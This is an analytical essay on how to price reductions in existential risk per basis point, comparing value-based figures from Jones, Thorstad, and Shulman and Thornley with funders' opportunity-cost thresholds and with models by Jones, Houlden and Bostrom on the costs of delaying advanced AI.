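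*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Because *r*, the risk per century, cancels, halving a 20% risk is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving a 2% risk. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also means that humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and the two effects offset each other exactly. However small *r* is, reducing only this century's risk can never be worth more than *v*, the value of one century of human life. Thorstad concludes that a high estimate of existential risk, which people often give as the reason to spend heavily on reducing it, does not raise the value of removing a given fraction in this model.

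A higher risk per century, *r*, lowers the price of a basis point, because removing one is worth 0.0001 × *v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century. At $100,000 per year of life, a century of life for 340 million Americans is worth $3,400 trillion, which happens to equal Jones's total for the Americans alive now. With no other discounting, the American price of a basis point is therefore $340 billion divided by *r*.

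| Risk of extinction in every century | American price per basis point |
|---|---|
| 20% | $1.7 trillion |
| 2% | $17 trillion |
| 0.2% | $170 trillion |

Even the lowest of these is five times Jones's price, so Thorstad's argument does not reduce the value of future people to zero. It does show that a price that counts future people, unlike one based only on people now alive, depends on a forecast of extinction risk over centuries, which nobody can make.

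Thorstad checks whether the result holds under more generous assumptions. If each century were better than the last by a constant amount, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk would be worth half a century like the present one, instead of a tenth. If value grew with the square of time, it would be worth about four and a half centuries. With the same growth and a risk of 0.2%, it would be worth nearly 50,000 centuries, so assumptions about growth matter far more when risk is low. If value did not grow, removing a tenth of a 20% risk from every century at once, which no known policy could do, would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

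### If the danger is temporary

People who expect both a high risk and a long future usually reply that the high risk won't last. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a species has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. On this view, if humanity gets through that period, the risk falls and stays low.

Thorstad adds this to the model by letting the risk stay at *r* for *N* centuries and then drop to a much lower level. With a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries of human life, 160 times the simple model's result. The American price per basis point would then be about $270 trillion. The result depends on both a short dangerous period and a very low risk afterwards. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the value falls to 0.4 centuries, and if the later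 risk is 1%, it falls to 1.6.

The length of the dangerous period matters because people must survive all of it to reach the safe period. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive Saturday, but the second will almost certainly die within the year even after surviving Saturday, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

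Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting safety are weak. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more unified. But China and India each have more than 15% of the world's people, so a single world government would protect at most about seven times as many people as either government does now. Thorstad thinks this is far too small a change to explain the necessary fall in risk. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more formally that as people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and survival is worth more, so a sensible society spends more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that risk in this model comes from consumption, while the risks people fear most, from AI and engineered diseases, come from new technology. He adds that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also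 direct one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that societies spend the best possible amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

The argument most relevant to AI is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves this argument aside as too large for the paper, but *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, develops it. Nuclear war is possible every year for as long as the weapons exist, but humanity might face the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. If people survive it, that risk may not return, and a well-behaved AI might remove others.

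The reply also argues that nobody should be sure of a constant extinction rate. Stern's 0.1% a year gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving a century, which sounds reasonable, but less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which sounds far too low. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally plausible should put the chance of surviving those 10,000 years at 18%, the same as for a constant rate of about 0.017%. The low estimate matters more over long periods because, if humanity survives that long, the risk was probably low.

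A small chance that the danger is temporary has a similar effect on the price. Suppose the risk is 20% this century, with a 5% chance of dropping to 0.1% per century afterwards and a 95% chance of never dropping. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 1.1 centuries of human life, eleven times the simple result. If the later risk were 0.01%, the same reduction would be worth a hundred times the simple result. The reply suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something secures humanity's survival. Asked why not 0.5% or 50%, its writer calls the number a subjective judgement.

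This answers Thorstad's claim that the value is modest, but it gives a ministry little practical guidance. Thorstad's claim requires near certainty that the danger will persist, which is hard to defend. A few percent chance that the danger will end is enough to undermine it, but the price then depends almost entirely on the exact percentage and on a guess about how safe later centuries will be.

### What a democracy would accept

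Shulman and Thornley think governments should not use a price that counts the loss of future generations, even if the argument for it is right. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a tiny reduction in risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive. A price of $270 trillion per basis point implies that the United States should give up nearly nine years of GDP to reduce the risk by one basis point.

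Shulman and Thornley describe what such a policy would involve. A government might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes on consumption and cut spending that does little for survival, such as pensions, much medical care, parks and the arts. Very cautious regulation would also delay cures and useful products. Voters would remove a government that did this, so no democracy could sustain the policy. Shulman and Thornley also see clear moral objections to imposing it on people who reject it.

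They also argue that little would be lost by sticking to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best measures for protecting future people, such as AI safety research and early detection of new diseases, also save present lives cheaply, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund them too. Once they are funded, each further measure has less risk left to reduce. In their illustration, there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and a detection network would halve the second. Whichever is adopted first removes half a percentage point of risk, and the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

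The example shows diminishing returns but not how steep they are. "Almost as much" is a judgement, and Shulman and Thornley say that their graph of the overlap is not to scale. A measure that removed fifty basis points of risk at $200 billion per basis point would fail their cautious test by a wide margin, yet it would halve a 1% risk. How much the two policies differ depends on whether such measures exist for AI.

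Cost-benefit analysis can take some account of future people through altruistic willingness to pay, the amount that present citizens would pay to honour their moral commitments. US agencies have already counted this kind of willingness to pay. When the Justice Department assessed a rule on access to public buildings, it said the benefits would justify the costs if people who do not use wheelchairs would pay a few pennies on average so that others could get in. If every American would pay $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild.

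Economists often leave altruism out of cost-benefit analysis because people who care about others should count the costs to them as well as the benefits, and the two tend to cancel out. Shulman and Thornley point out that future generations would benefit from the refuges without paying for them, so they would have no costs to offset their benefits.

Willingness to pay of this kind can change. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure was 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley take this as a reason to persuade voters, and they note that concern for the environment went from a fringe cause to a major one in about six decades. Judging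 by these results, any supplement based on a survey would also depend heavily on how the survey framed the question.

A harder objection is that future people cannot vote, so asking whether present voters would accept a cost lets one side of the conflict decide it. Governments already protect some people who have no vote, such as children, and few would say that children's safety is worth only what adult voters are willing to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley reply partly on moral grounds, since people who care about the far future have reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences. They also argue that a movement that seemed ready to use the state to burden the living would lose the trust it needs, leaving both present and future people worse off. They therefore want people who share their concern for the future to commit to cost-benefit analysis plus altruistic willingness to pay,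 in private as well as in public.

The practical reply is more convincing. A finance minister who published a price of $1.7 trillion per basis point, which assumes the world stays dangerous, would be relying on a forecast about the twenty-third century to defend a number 26 times as high as Shulman and Thornley's cautious $65 billion.

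## What the money would otherwise buy

The prices in the last three sections are value-based thresholds, calculated from what a catastrophe would destroy. A country gains by buying a basis point of risk reduction at any lower price. A funder with limited money needs an opportunity-cost threshold, which is the cost per basis point of the most expensive project it can still afford after buying all the cheaper ones.

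### Four projects and $10 billion

Suppose a charitable fund has $10 billion, values a basis point at $20 billion, and could support four projects.

| Project | Cost | Risk removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 billion | 2 basis points | $0.5 billion |
| B | $3 billion | 3 basis points | $1 billion |
| C | $6 billion | 2 basis points | $3 billion |
| D | $10 billion | 1 basis point | $10 billion |

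Every project passes the value-based test, since even D costs only half of what a basis point is worth to the fund. But if D's organisers apply first and the fund agrees, it will spend its whole $10 billion budget on removing one basis point of risk, when A, B and C together would have removed seven for the same amount.

A threshold of $3 billion per basis point, the cost of C, prevents this. The same threshold applies to projects proposed later. Suppose a fifth project would remove one basis point for $4 billion. Funding it would mean taking $4 billion from C, where the money would have removed one and a third basis points, so the world would be slightly less safe.

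With $20 billion, the fund could buy all four projects, and its threshold would rise to $10 billion, the cost of D. If it had more money and nothing else to buy, it should accept any new project that cost less than $20 billion per basis point, and only in that case would the two kinds of threshold be equal.

SoGive, a charity evaluator, proposed a threshold for existential risk work in *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism*. A fund needs a threshold because proposals arrive over many years, and it must decide on early ones before seeing later ones. It therefore can't rank all the projects and fund them from the cheapest upwards until the money runs out, as one reader suggested. Cotra (2021), then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described the rule it used in the interview *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. Spending a dollar today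 means giving up whatever the fund's last dollar would have bought, so each year the fund should support everything that is a better use of money than that and save the rest.

A fund's alternatives also depend on what other funds do. NunoSempere describes two funders who both like project A best. If one holds back, the other will pay for A, and the first can spend its money on something else. Both have a reason to wait, so A could go unfunded even though both want it funded.

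### NunoSempere's three questions

SoGive commissioned NunoSempere's analysis a few years before he published it in July 2026, and he introduces it as very old work. He separates three questions that a price can answer:

- How much is averting the catastrophe worth? Multiply the number of people by a high value of life, such as $50,000 to $100,000 per year.
- Would the money do more good in global health? Multiply the number of people by about $5,000, roughly what it costs to save a life through the cheapest charities.
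- Which existential risk project should get the money? Find the cheapest basis point still for sale. No value of life is needed.

A one-basis-point reduction in extinction risk prevents 800,000 expected deaths. Global health charities that save a life for $5,000 could prevent as many for $4 billion. A donor who counts only people now alive, and who could give to either cause, should not pay more than $4 billion for that reduction while charities can still save lives for $5,000 each. NunoSempere's thresholds are for choosing among existential risk projects.

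### His three thresholds

NunoSempere's estimate is the lowest, at about $5.4 million per basis point, with a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. He divides the money available for reducing existential risk, $3 billion to $15 billion, by the risk itself, which he puts at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. For example, if funders have $9 billion and the risk is 18%, or 1,800 basis points, they could remove all of it at $5 million per basis point. Funders who refuse to pay that much are certain to have money left over, even if they find enough projects to remove the whole risk, so they should pay at least $5 million. NunoSempere thinks they should be eager to fund anything cheaper.

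The reasoning is sound as long as the money has no other purpose, but it oddly gives a lower floor to people who think the risk is greater, because the same money is divided among more basis points of risk. With $9 billion, the floor is about $13 million per basis point at a 7% risk and $3 million at 30%.

The funding figure is also out of date. NunoSempere reasoned that Open Philanthropy had around $10 billion, not all of it for existential risk, and that other funders might add more. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and is expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. All the funders on the list together are expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total, though some of the money is counted twice. At the 2026 rate, his low estimate of the total would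 last less than two years.

His middle threshold is the cost of reducing risk by one basis point through ordinary technical research on AI safety, such as the work supported by MATS, a training programme that gives promising researchers experienced mentors. He calculates it by dividing what the whole AI safety community has cost by the risk it has removed. He had first wanted to use the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grant-maker, as the benchmark, but its results vary too much from year to year and it spends only about an hour on each grant.

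| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Risk removed so far | 0.01% to 2% (1 to 200 basis points) |
| People in the field | 300 to 10,000 |
| Yearly cost per person | $70,000 to $150,000 |
| Average years worked so far | 3 to 7 |

If 1,000 people have worked for five years at $100,000 a year each, their work has cost $500 million. If it has reduced risk by 20 basis points, each basis point has cost $25 million. Across the full ranges of inputs, the estimates run from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million.

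His staffing range draws on a 2022 count of 100 to 800 full-time people. The field had grown to about 1,100 by 2025, but that is still well inside his staffing range, so the outdated count matters little. SoGive's editors doubted all four inputs. They suspected that the community had removed more risk than he assumed, with fewer people, shorter careers and higher costs per person. All of these except the higher costs would lower the estimated cost of reducing risk by a basis point.

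The weakest input is the estimate of how much risk the community has removed so far. NunoSempere defends it only by saying that the true figure is surely between 0.01% and 5%. He also counts only the good the community has done, although he says that people from the same circles helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success attracted less scrupulous imitators. If the community has raised the risk on balance, its record can't be used to estimate a price for reducing it.

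The choice of summary statistic matters as much as the inputs. The median in NunoSempere's simulations is $27 million per basis point, but the average is $94 billion, because in a few simulations the community has removed almost no risk. If a $10 million project is equally likely to remove one basis point or a thousandth of one, the cost per basis point is either $10 million or $10 billion, which averages about $5 billion. But the project removes about half a basis point on average, so a donor who funds many such projects will pay about $20 million per basis point. This second measure, cost divided by average risk removed, is more useful. On it, NunoSempere's benchmark is $7.4 million, only about twice his floor.

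The highest threshold is about $3 billion per basis point of risk reduction, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. He imagines a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and cuts the risk from 100% to zero. Employing 30 million people at $70,000 a year for 15 years would cost about $31.5 trillion, or $3.15 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. He doubts that humanity could organise anything larger against a threat as ambiguous as AI. He would therefore reject anything that costs more per basis point without further study, because it could not be scaled up to solve the problem.

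This ceiling assumes that the catastrophe is otherwise certain. If the risk were 7% to 30%, as he assumes for the floor, the same effort could remove only 700 to 3,000 basis points, at about $10 billion to $45 billion each. A smaller risk might take less effort to remove, but not necessarily. The $3 billion figure is a reasonable warning sign, but it is too uncertain to justify automatically rejecting projects that cost more.

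### Other published prices

Most of the other prices come from answers to a question that a user called Linch asked in 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their giving to do as much good as possible. Linch's own answer was $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, based on a feel for the grants then available. Zach Stein-Perlman suggested $25 million to $50 million. He would have been sad to see $100 million spent on one basis point because he thought the money could achieve more through good grants.

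SoGive took the median of the answers it collected, $1 billion (£750 million), as its tentative standard. The answers are not entirely independent, because another forum member worked out his prices from Linch's. Linch warned in 2022 that the numbers were off the cuff and that too many people might build on them. By then Linch also saw more reasons to raise the range than to lower it.

NunoSempere's list includes an illustration from the research group Rethink Priorities in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which would make it the cheapest on the list, but the conversion appears to be wrong. A cut of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so each basis point costs $133 million to $333 million. If the 0.6% is a fraction of the existing risk, the cost per basis point is higher.

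Open Philanthropy's estimate of $20 billion per basis point comes from Cotra, who looked for one programme that could absorb most of its money without losing effectiveness. She chose medical research that would shorten the response to a new disease from many months to a few weeks. The world would probably learn to do this eventually, but the money might bring the date forward, for example from 2041 to 2040, and remove part of one year's risk from disease. This comes to about $200 trillion per world saved, which is equivalent to the $20 billion figure.

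Saving the world by this route would therefore cost $200 trillion. Cotra thought that doing so could be worth several times as much. She meant the estimate to be pessimistic and expected work on AI to be more cost-effective, so it does not represent the cost of reducing AI risk. At $20 billion per basis point, each of the 800,000 lives saved in expectation costs $25,000, five times the global health figure. The programme is more cost-effective than malaria prevention only for donors who also count future people.

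| Price per basis point | Source | Whose money | Whose lives | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | NunoSempere, floor | Existential risk funders | None priced | What should funders always be willing to pay? |
| $27 million | NunoSempere, benchmark | Existential risk funders | None priced | What would ordinary safety research achieve? |
| $100 million to $1 billion | Linch | Existential risk funders | None priced | What do current grants seem to achieve? |
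| $133 million to $333 million (published as $1.6 million to $4 million) | Rethink Priorities | Hypothetical | None priced | How might such a project compare with global health? |
| $1 billion | SoGive | Its donors | None priced | What do other people suggest? |
| $3 billion | NunoSempere, ceiling | All of humanity's | None priced | What is the most that humanity could organise? |
| $4 billion | Global health comparison | Donors to any cause | Everyone now alive | Would the money save more lives elsewhere? |
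| $20 billion | Cotra | Open Philanthropy's | None priced | What would a very large biosecurity programme cost? |
| $65 billion | Shulman and Thornley | American taxpayers' | Americans | What is the reduction worth? |
| $340 billion | Jones | Americans' | Americans | What is the reduction worth? |

The last price is about 63,000 times the first, but one person could accept both. They might believe that reducing the risk by one basis point is worth $340 billion to Americans and still refuse to spend more than $30 million of a small fund's money on it, because the fund could buy the same reduction elsewhere for $30 million.

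### How the right price moves

An opportunity-cost price can change within months, whereas a value-based price changes slowly, with incomes and population. At present, the most likely cause of a rapid change is new money. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at the same price, into a public benefit fund.

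Nobody knows how much of this will go towards AI risk. If a tenth of the founders' pledge went there, the middle of NunoSempere's funding range would rise from $9 billion to about $20 billion, and the floor from about $5 million to $11 million per basis point. If the whole pledge did, the floor would be about $65 million, more than double his median for ordinary safety research. He anticipated this, writing that a new billionaire who paid for all the plausible technical research would make his benchmark useless.

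Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and a fall in the share price would shrink the pledges. A fund that expects wealthy new donors should raise its threshold now, because other donors may soon fund the projects it is saving for.

The price also rises as funders use up the cheap projects. Once the fund in the earlier example has paid for A and B, every remaining project costs at least $3 billion per basis point, so a threshold of $1 billion would rule them all out. The fund could then raise its threshold or wait for something better. Waiting has some appeal because money invested at 5% a year grows by 63% in ten years. A fund that pays $3 billion for a basis point today should therefore believe that a basis point will cost more than $4.9 billion in ten years, or that the catastrophe may come first.

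How close the danger is affects both sides of that choice. Cotra expected the best opportunities in AI safety to come five to ten years before AI transforms the world. Earlier than that, funders know too little about what form the danger will take, and few people want to work on it. Later, there may be so much other funding that a charity's share makes little difference. In 2021 her median date for such AI was about 2055, so the best time to spend would be the late 2040s. A funder who now expects such AI within five years has already missed the best time, and should lower its standards and spend its reserves faster, since a dollar saved until after the danger has passed removes no risk.

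### Whether a government faces the same limit

A charitable fund can't spend more than it has, but a government can tax and borrow. If a government values a basis point at $20 billion, it should fund all four projects in the example, which together remove eight basis points for $20 billion. Project D would use money that taxpayers would otherwise spend on themselves, but by assumption they would rather have the extra safety. A government that can raise money freely can therefore treat a price based on the VSL as an opportunity-cost price, with private consumption as the alternative. Jones considers this kind of decision when he asks what share of GDP a society should spend.

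Few officials have that freedom. An AI safety office with a fixed annual budget is in the same position as the fund, or as a health service that gives up other care whenever it overpays for a drug. The finance ministry could use the high price to decide how big the office's budget should be, and the office could use a lower one to decide what to buy.

A shortage of people may also limit how much can be spent well. In 2021 Open Philanthropy had more money than good projects to fund, and Cotra chose biosecurity for her large programme partly because the AI safety field was too small to absorb the money. A government that put $20 billion into a field of about 1,100 people would mostly raise their salaries at first. It could train more people, but that would take years.

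In *Rethinking the Value of Life*, the economist James Broughel (2020) argues that the value of a statistical life is the wrong measure for governments because it ignores what society gives up. He imagines a dying billionaire with no heirs who would spend his whole fortune on a few more hours of life support. If a government went by the billionaire's willingness to pay, it would spend billions on those hours, even though the money could save hundreds of other people. Broughel would instead value preventing a death by the money it saves society, such as the cost of replacing a worker.

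His complaint about alternatives is fair. At Jones's price, reducing the risk by one basis point costs $340 billion, or $10 million for each of the 34,000 American lives it is expected to save. If road safety measures that save a life for $2 million remain unfunded, spending the same amount on them would save 170,000 people. A government that can afford both should fund both, but one with a fixed budget should fund road safety first.

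Broughel's replacement for the VSL is much less convincing. It can give retired people a negative value, and he accepts that air pollution may save money on balance by killing people who consume more than they produce. Kip Viscusi, an economist and longtime VSL researcher, replied in *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (The Regulatory Review, 2020) that agencies used to value deaths by lost earnings and medical costs, which greatly underestimated what people would pay for safety. Broughel's method also fits extinction poorly, because nobody would be left to replace the workers, and the buildings and knowledge that he says outlast each person would be lost too.

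### Deaths caused by the cost itself

Viscusi and Broughel also agree that an expensive safety measure can kill people. Regulation raises costs and lowers incomes, and people with less money spend less on their own health and safety. If they cut that spending by ten cents for every dollar they lose, and one more person dies for every $10 million cut, a rule that costs $100 million causes one death and has to prevent more than one to save lives overall.

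Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, estimated that rules costing more than $99.3 million per life saved increase deaths overall. They later estimated this threshold at $108.5 million for 2019, with a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million, in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*.

Published willingness-to-pay figures for reducing AI risk are far below this cut-off. One basis point of extinction risk equals 34,000 expected American deaths, so a measure would have to cost about $3.7 trillion per basis point before lower incomes killed more Americans than it saved. At Jones's figure of $340 billion per basis point, lower incomes would cause about 3,100 deaths, offsetting 9% of the benefit. A cost-benefit analysis should not subtract these deaths from the benefit, because it already counts every dollar people lose, including those they would have spent on their health.

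The argument is stronger when it is uncertain whether a measure will work, because the deaths from lower incomes happen whether or not it does. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would cause about 3,700 such deaths. To save more Americans than that, it would have to cut the risk of the global catastrophe they consider by at least 1 in 50,000 (a fifth of a basis point).

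## The cost of slower AI

Some safety measures cost little money but delay the benefits of AI. If a regulator requires three months of testing before a company releases a model, the testers' salaries are a small part of the cost. Most of the cost is the benefits people would have gained from using the model in those months, such as higher output or better medical treatment. A price per basis point of risk reduction can still be used to decide whether the delay is worthwhile, but someone first has to estimate the value of those lost benefits.

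### What a 90-day wait costs

If a new model would add 1% of US GDP a year, or about $310 billion, a 90-day delay would forgo roughly $75 billion of output. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious price of $65 billion per basis point, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 1.2 basis points or so. At Jones's $340 billion, a reduction of about 0.22 basis points (1 in 45,000) is enough. The much lower prices that charitable funds use don't suit this decision, because a regulator that cancels the delay doesn't get $75 billion to spend on safety grants.

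The $75 billion figure holds only if the model's contribution stays constant. If AI were to add a further 1% of GDP every year, a 90-day delay would leave the economy about a quarter of a percent smaller in every later year. Over ten years the loss would come to about $750 billion. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce catastrophic risk by 11.5 basis points at the lower price or 2.2 at the higher one.

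Delayed medical benefits raise the cost further. About 3 million Americans die each year, or about 740,000 every 90 days. If the model would have prevented 1% of those deaths, a 90-day wait would lead to 7,400 more deaths, even if they happen years later, because new drugs would reach patients 90 days late. Those lives are worth $52 billion at Shulman and Thornley's value of a statistical life and $74 billion at Jones's. Adding them to the original $75 billion raises the required cut in risk to about 2 basis points at the lower price and 0.44 at the higher one.

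If AI would have prevented half of all deaths during the wait, waiting would lead to 370,000 more American deaths. Each basis point of catastrophic risk amounts to 34,000 expected American deaths, so the wait would have to remove about 11 basis points to save as many people as it lost. But most of the people medicine saves are old. If they had 14.5 years left on average, like the typical Covid-19 victim, the wait would have to remove about 4 basis points to save as many years of life as it lost.

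### Faster growth against extinction

Jones considered AI with far larger benefits before he built his spending model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, starts with an AI that raises consumption by *g* every year it runs and has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

*v*(*c*) < *g*/δ

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for Americans today. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, running the AI for another year gains 10% of a year's consumption and has an expected loss of 1% of 6 years' consumption, or 6% of a year's, so people should run it. With a risk of 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so they should never switch it on.

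As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, until running the AI is no longer worthwhile. How soon that happens depends on γ (θ in the spending model), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. If the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction and γ is 1, people should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, having become 57% richer and taken a 4% risk.

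The second version of the model has a single decision. Society either adopts the AI permanently and faces a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it and grows at 2% a year. The highest risk worth taking is

δ* = 1 − *U*(without AI)/*U*(with AI)

where *U* is the discounted wellbeing of everyone who will live if no catastrophe happens. The table gives this cut-off for AI that raises growth to 10%, and for AI that makes consumption infinite at once.

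| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk, because wellbeing has an upper limit. If an average American's year is worth 6 units today, no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. A gain from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one-seventh, about 14%. The 7.1% figure is half that because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the limit anyway.

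The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling. Jones assumes that people discount the future by 1% a year and that another 1% die each year. Cutting the death rate to 0.5% lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. People should accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything for that gain, even without any extra consumption. Part of the gain comes from a larger population, because the model keeps the birth rate the same while fewer people die.

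In the infinite-consumption case with γ at 2, Jones finds that a lower discount rate reduces the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them.

At the cut-off, society is no better off with the AI than without it, so nobody should aim for that level of risk. Jones notes that his model leaves out the option of waiting until the AI is safer, but his formulas can still be used to calculate the harm from waiting. With γ at 2, postponing 10% growth by 90 days does as much harm as adding about 5 basis points to the risk of extinction. If the AI would also halve the death rate, the delay does as much harm as adding about 16 basis points.

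### Adding a pause to Jones's model

In *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a summary and extension of Jones's paper, Tom Houlden added an option missing from Jones's model by letting the economy grow at 2% a year when the AI is off. This makes running the AI less attractive, and in one case the best running time falls from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, for AI that raises growth to 30%. The pause made people better off only when extra consumption lost its value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. In the best case it raised the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses in other cases were around 0.4%. This makes sense because people who keep gaining from growth run the AI for decades and benefit from the lower risk each year.

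When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% for each year of waiting, the best choice was a pause of 5 or even 13 years in some cases and no pause in many others. A 13-year pause cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind these results and said that the corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in some additional cases. The original results therefore can't support the claim that pauses are rarely worthwhile.

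### Superintelligence for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a mainstream subject, argues that long delays have a heavy cost in lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it now raises their life expectancy if

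(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom therefore adds the possibility that safety work lowers the risk over time, and calculates how long people should wait.

| Yearly fall in risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
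|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is most useful when safety work progresses at an intermediate speed. If safety work achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for little gain, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

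Discounting future years at 3% lengthens many waits. The 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years, and the wait for a starting risk of 80% with 1% yearly progress grows from 14 years to 76. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, many waits shrink again, and the 2.6-year wait disappears.

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. The best pause in this scenario is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, and 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%. He summarises the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the system is developed quickly and deployed after a brief pause.

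People would not agree on these dates. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off favors an earlier launch. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for example if development moved to less careful countries, or if computing power kept growing and made progress explosive once the pause ended.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Other readers questioned why Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to his book. Bostrom replied that the paper examines the interests of existing people without claiming that this is the right standard, or the one he would endorse all things considered. Counting future generations would make the optimal delay much longer, because they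 would lose far more from extinction than from a few years' delay.

The paper's death rates are inconsistent. Bostrom represents an average of 40 years left by assuming that 1 person in 40 dies every year, though other patterns of death would give the same average. His assumption implies about 200 million deaths a year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The difference matters because deaths during the wait are the main harm from waiting.

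If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, launching now gives people an 80% chance of the long life. If 2.5% of people die during a year's wait, the remaining 97.5% have an 82% chance, so the overall chance is still about 80% and there is hardly any reason to wait. If only 0.75% die, the overall chance rises to 81.4%. Even with death rates rising as today's population ages, it would be about 85% after a ten-year wait. The best delay is then roughly a decade, compared with Bostrom's eight months. With his 3% discount rate and a better life afterwards, the best delay is a little over two years, whereas with his own figures it is best to launch at once.

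Bostrom's results also depend on medicine making little progress without superintelligence. He accepts that if an anti-ageing treatment were on the way, launching in 50 years might make sense, but he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is.

### Whether faster growth can be safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that slowing down may not reduce risk, although it always does in these models. They note that standing still is already dangerous because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases exist. Suppose existing technology has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and developing the defences that remove the danger will take 20 years at today's pace. The total risk is about 2%. At twice the pace, people are exposed for ten years and the risk is about 1%.

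Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies spend more on safety. Under good policy, the yearly risk of catastrophe may rise with wealth at first and later fall, and faster growth makes it start falling sooner.

The argument requires the acceleration to be neutral between sectors, so that protective technology speeds up along with everything else, as the 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper specifies. It also requires governments to spend their new wealth on safety, and Thorstad doubts they will.

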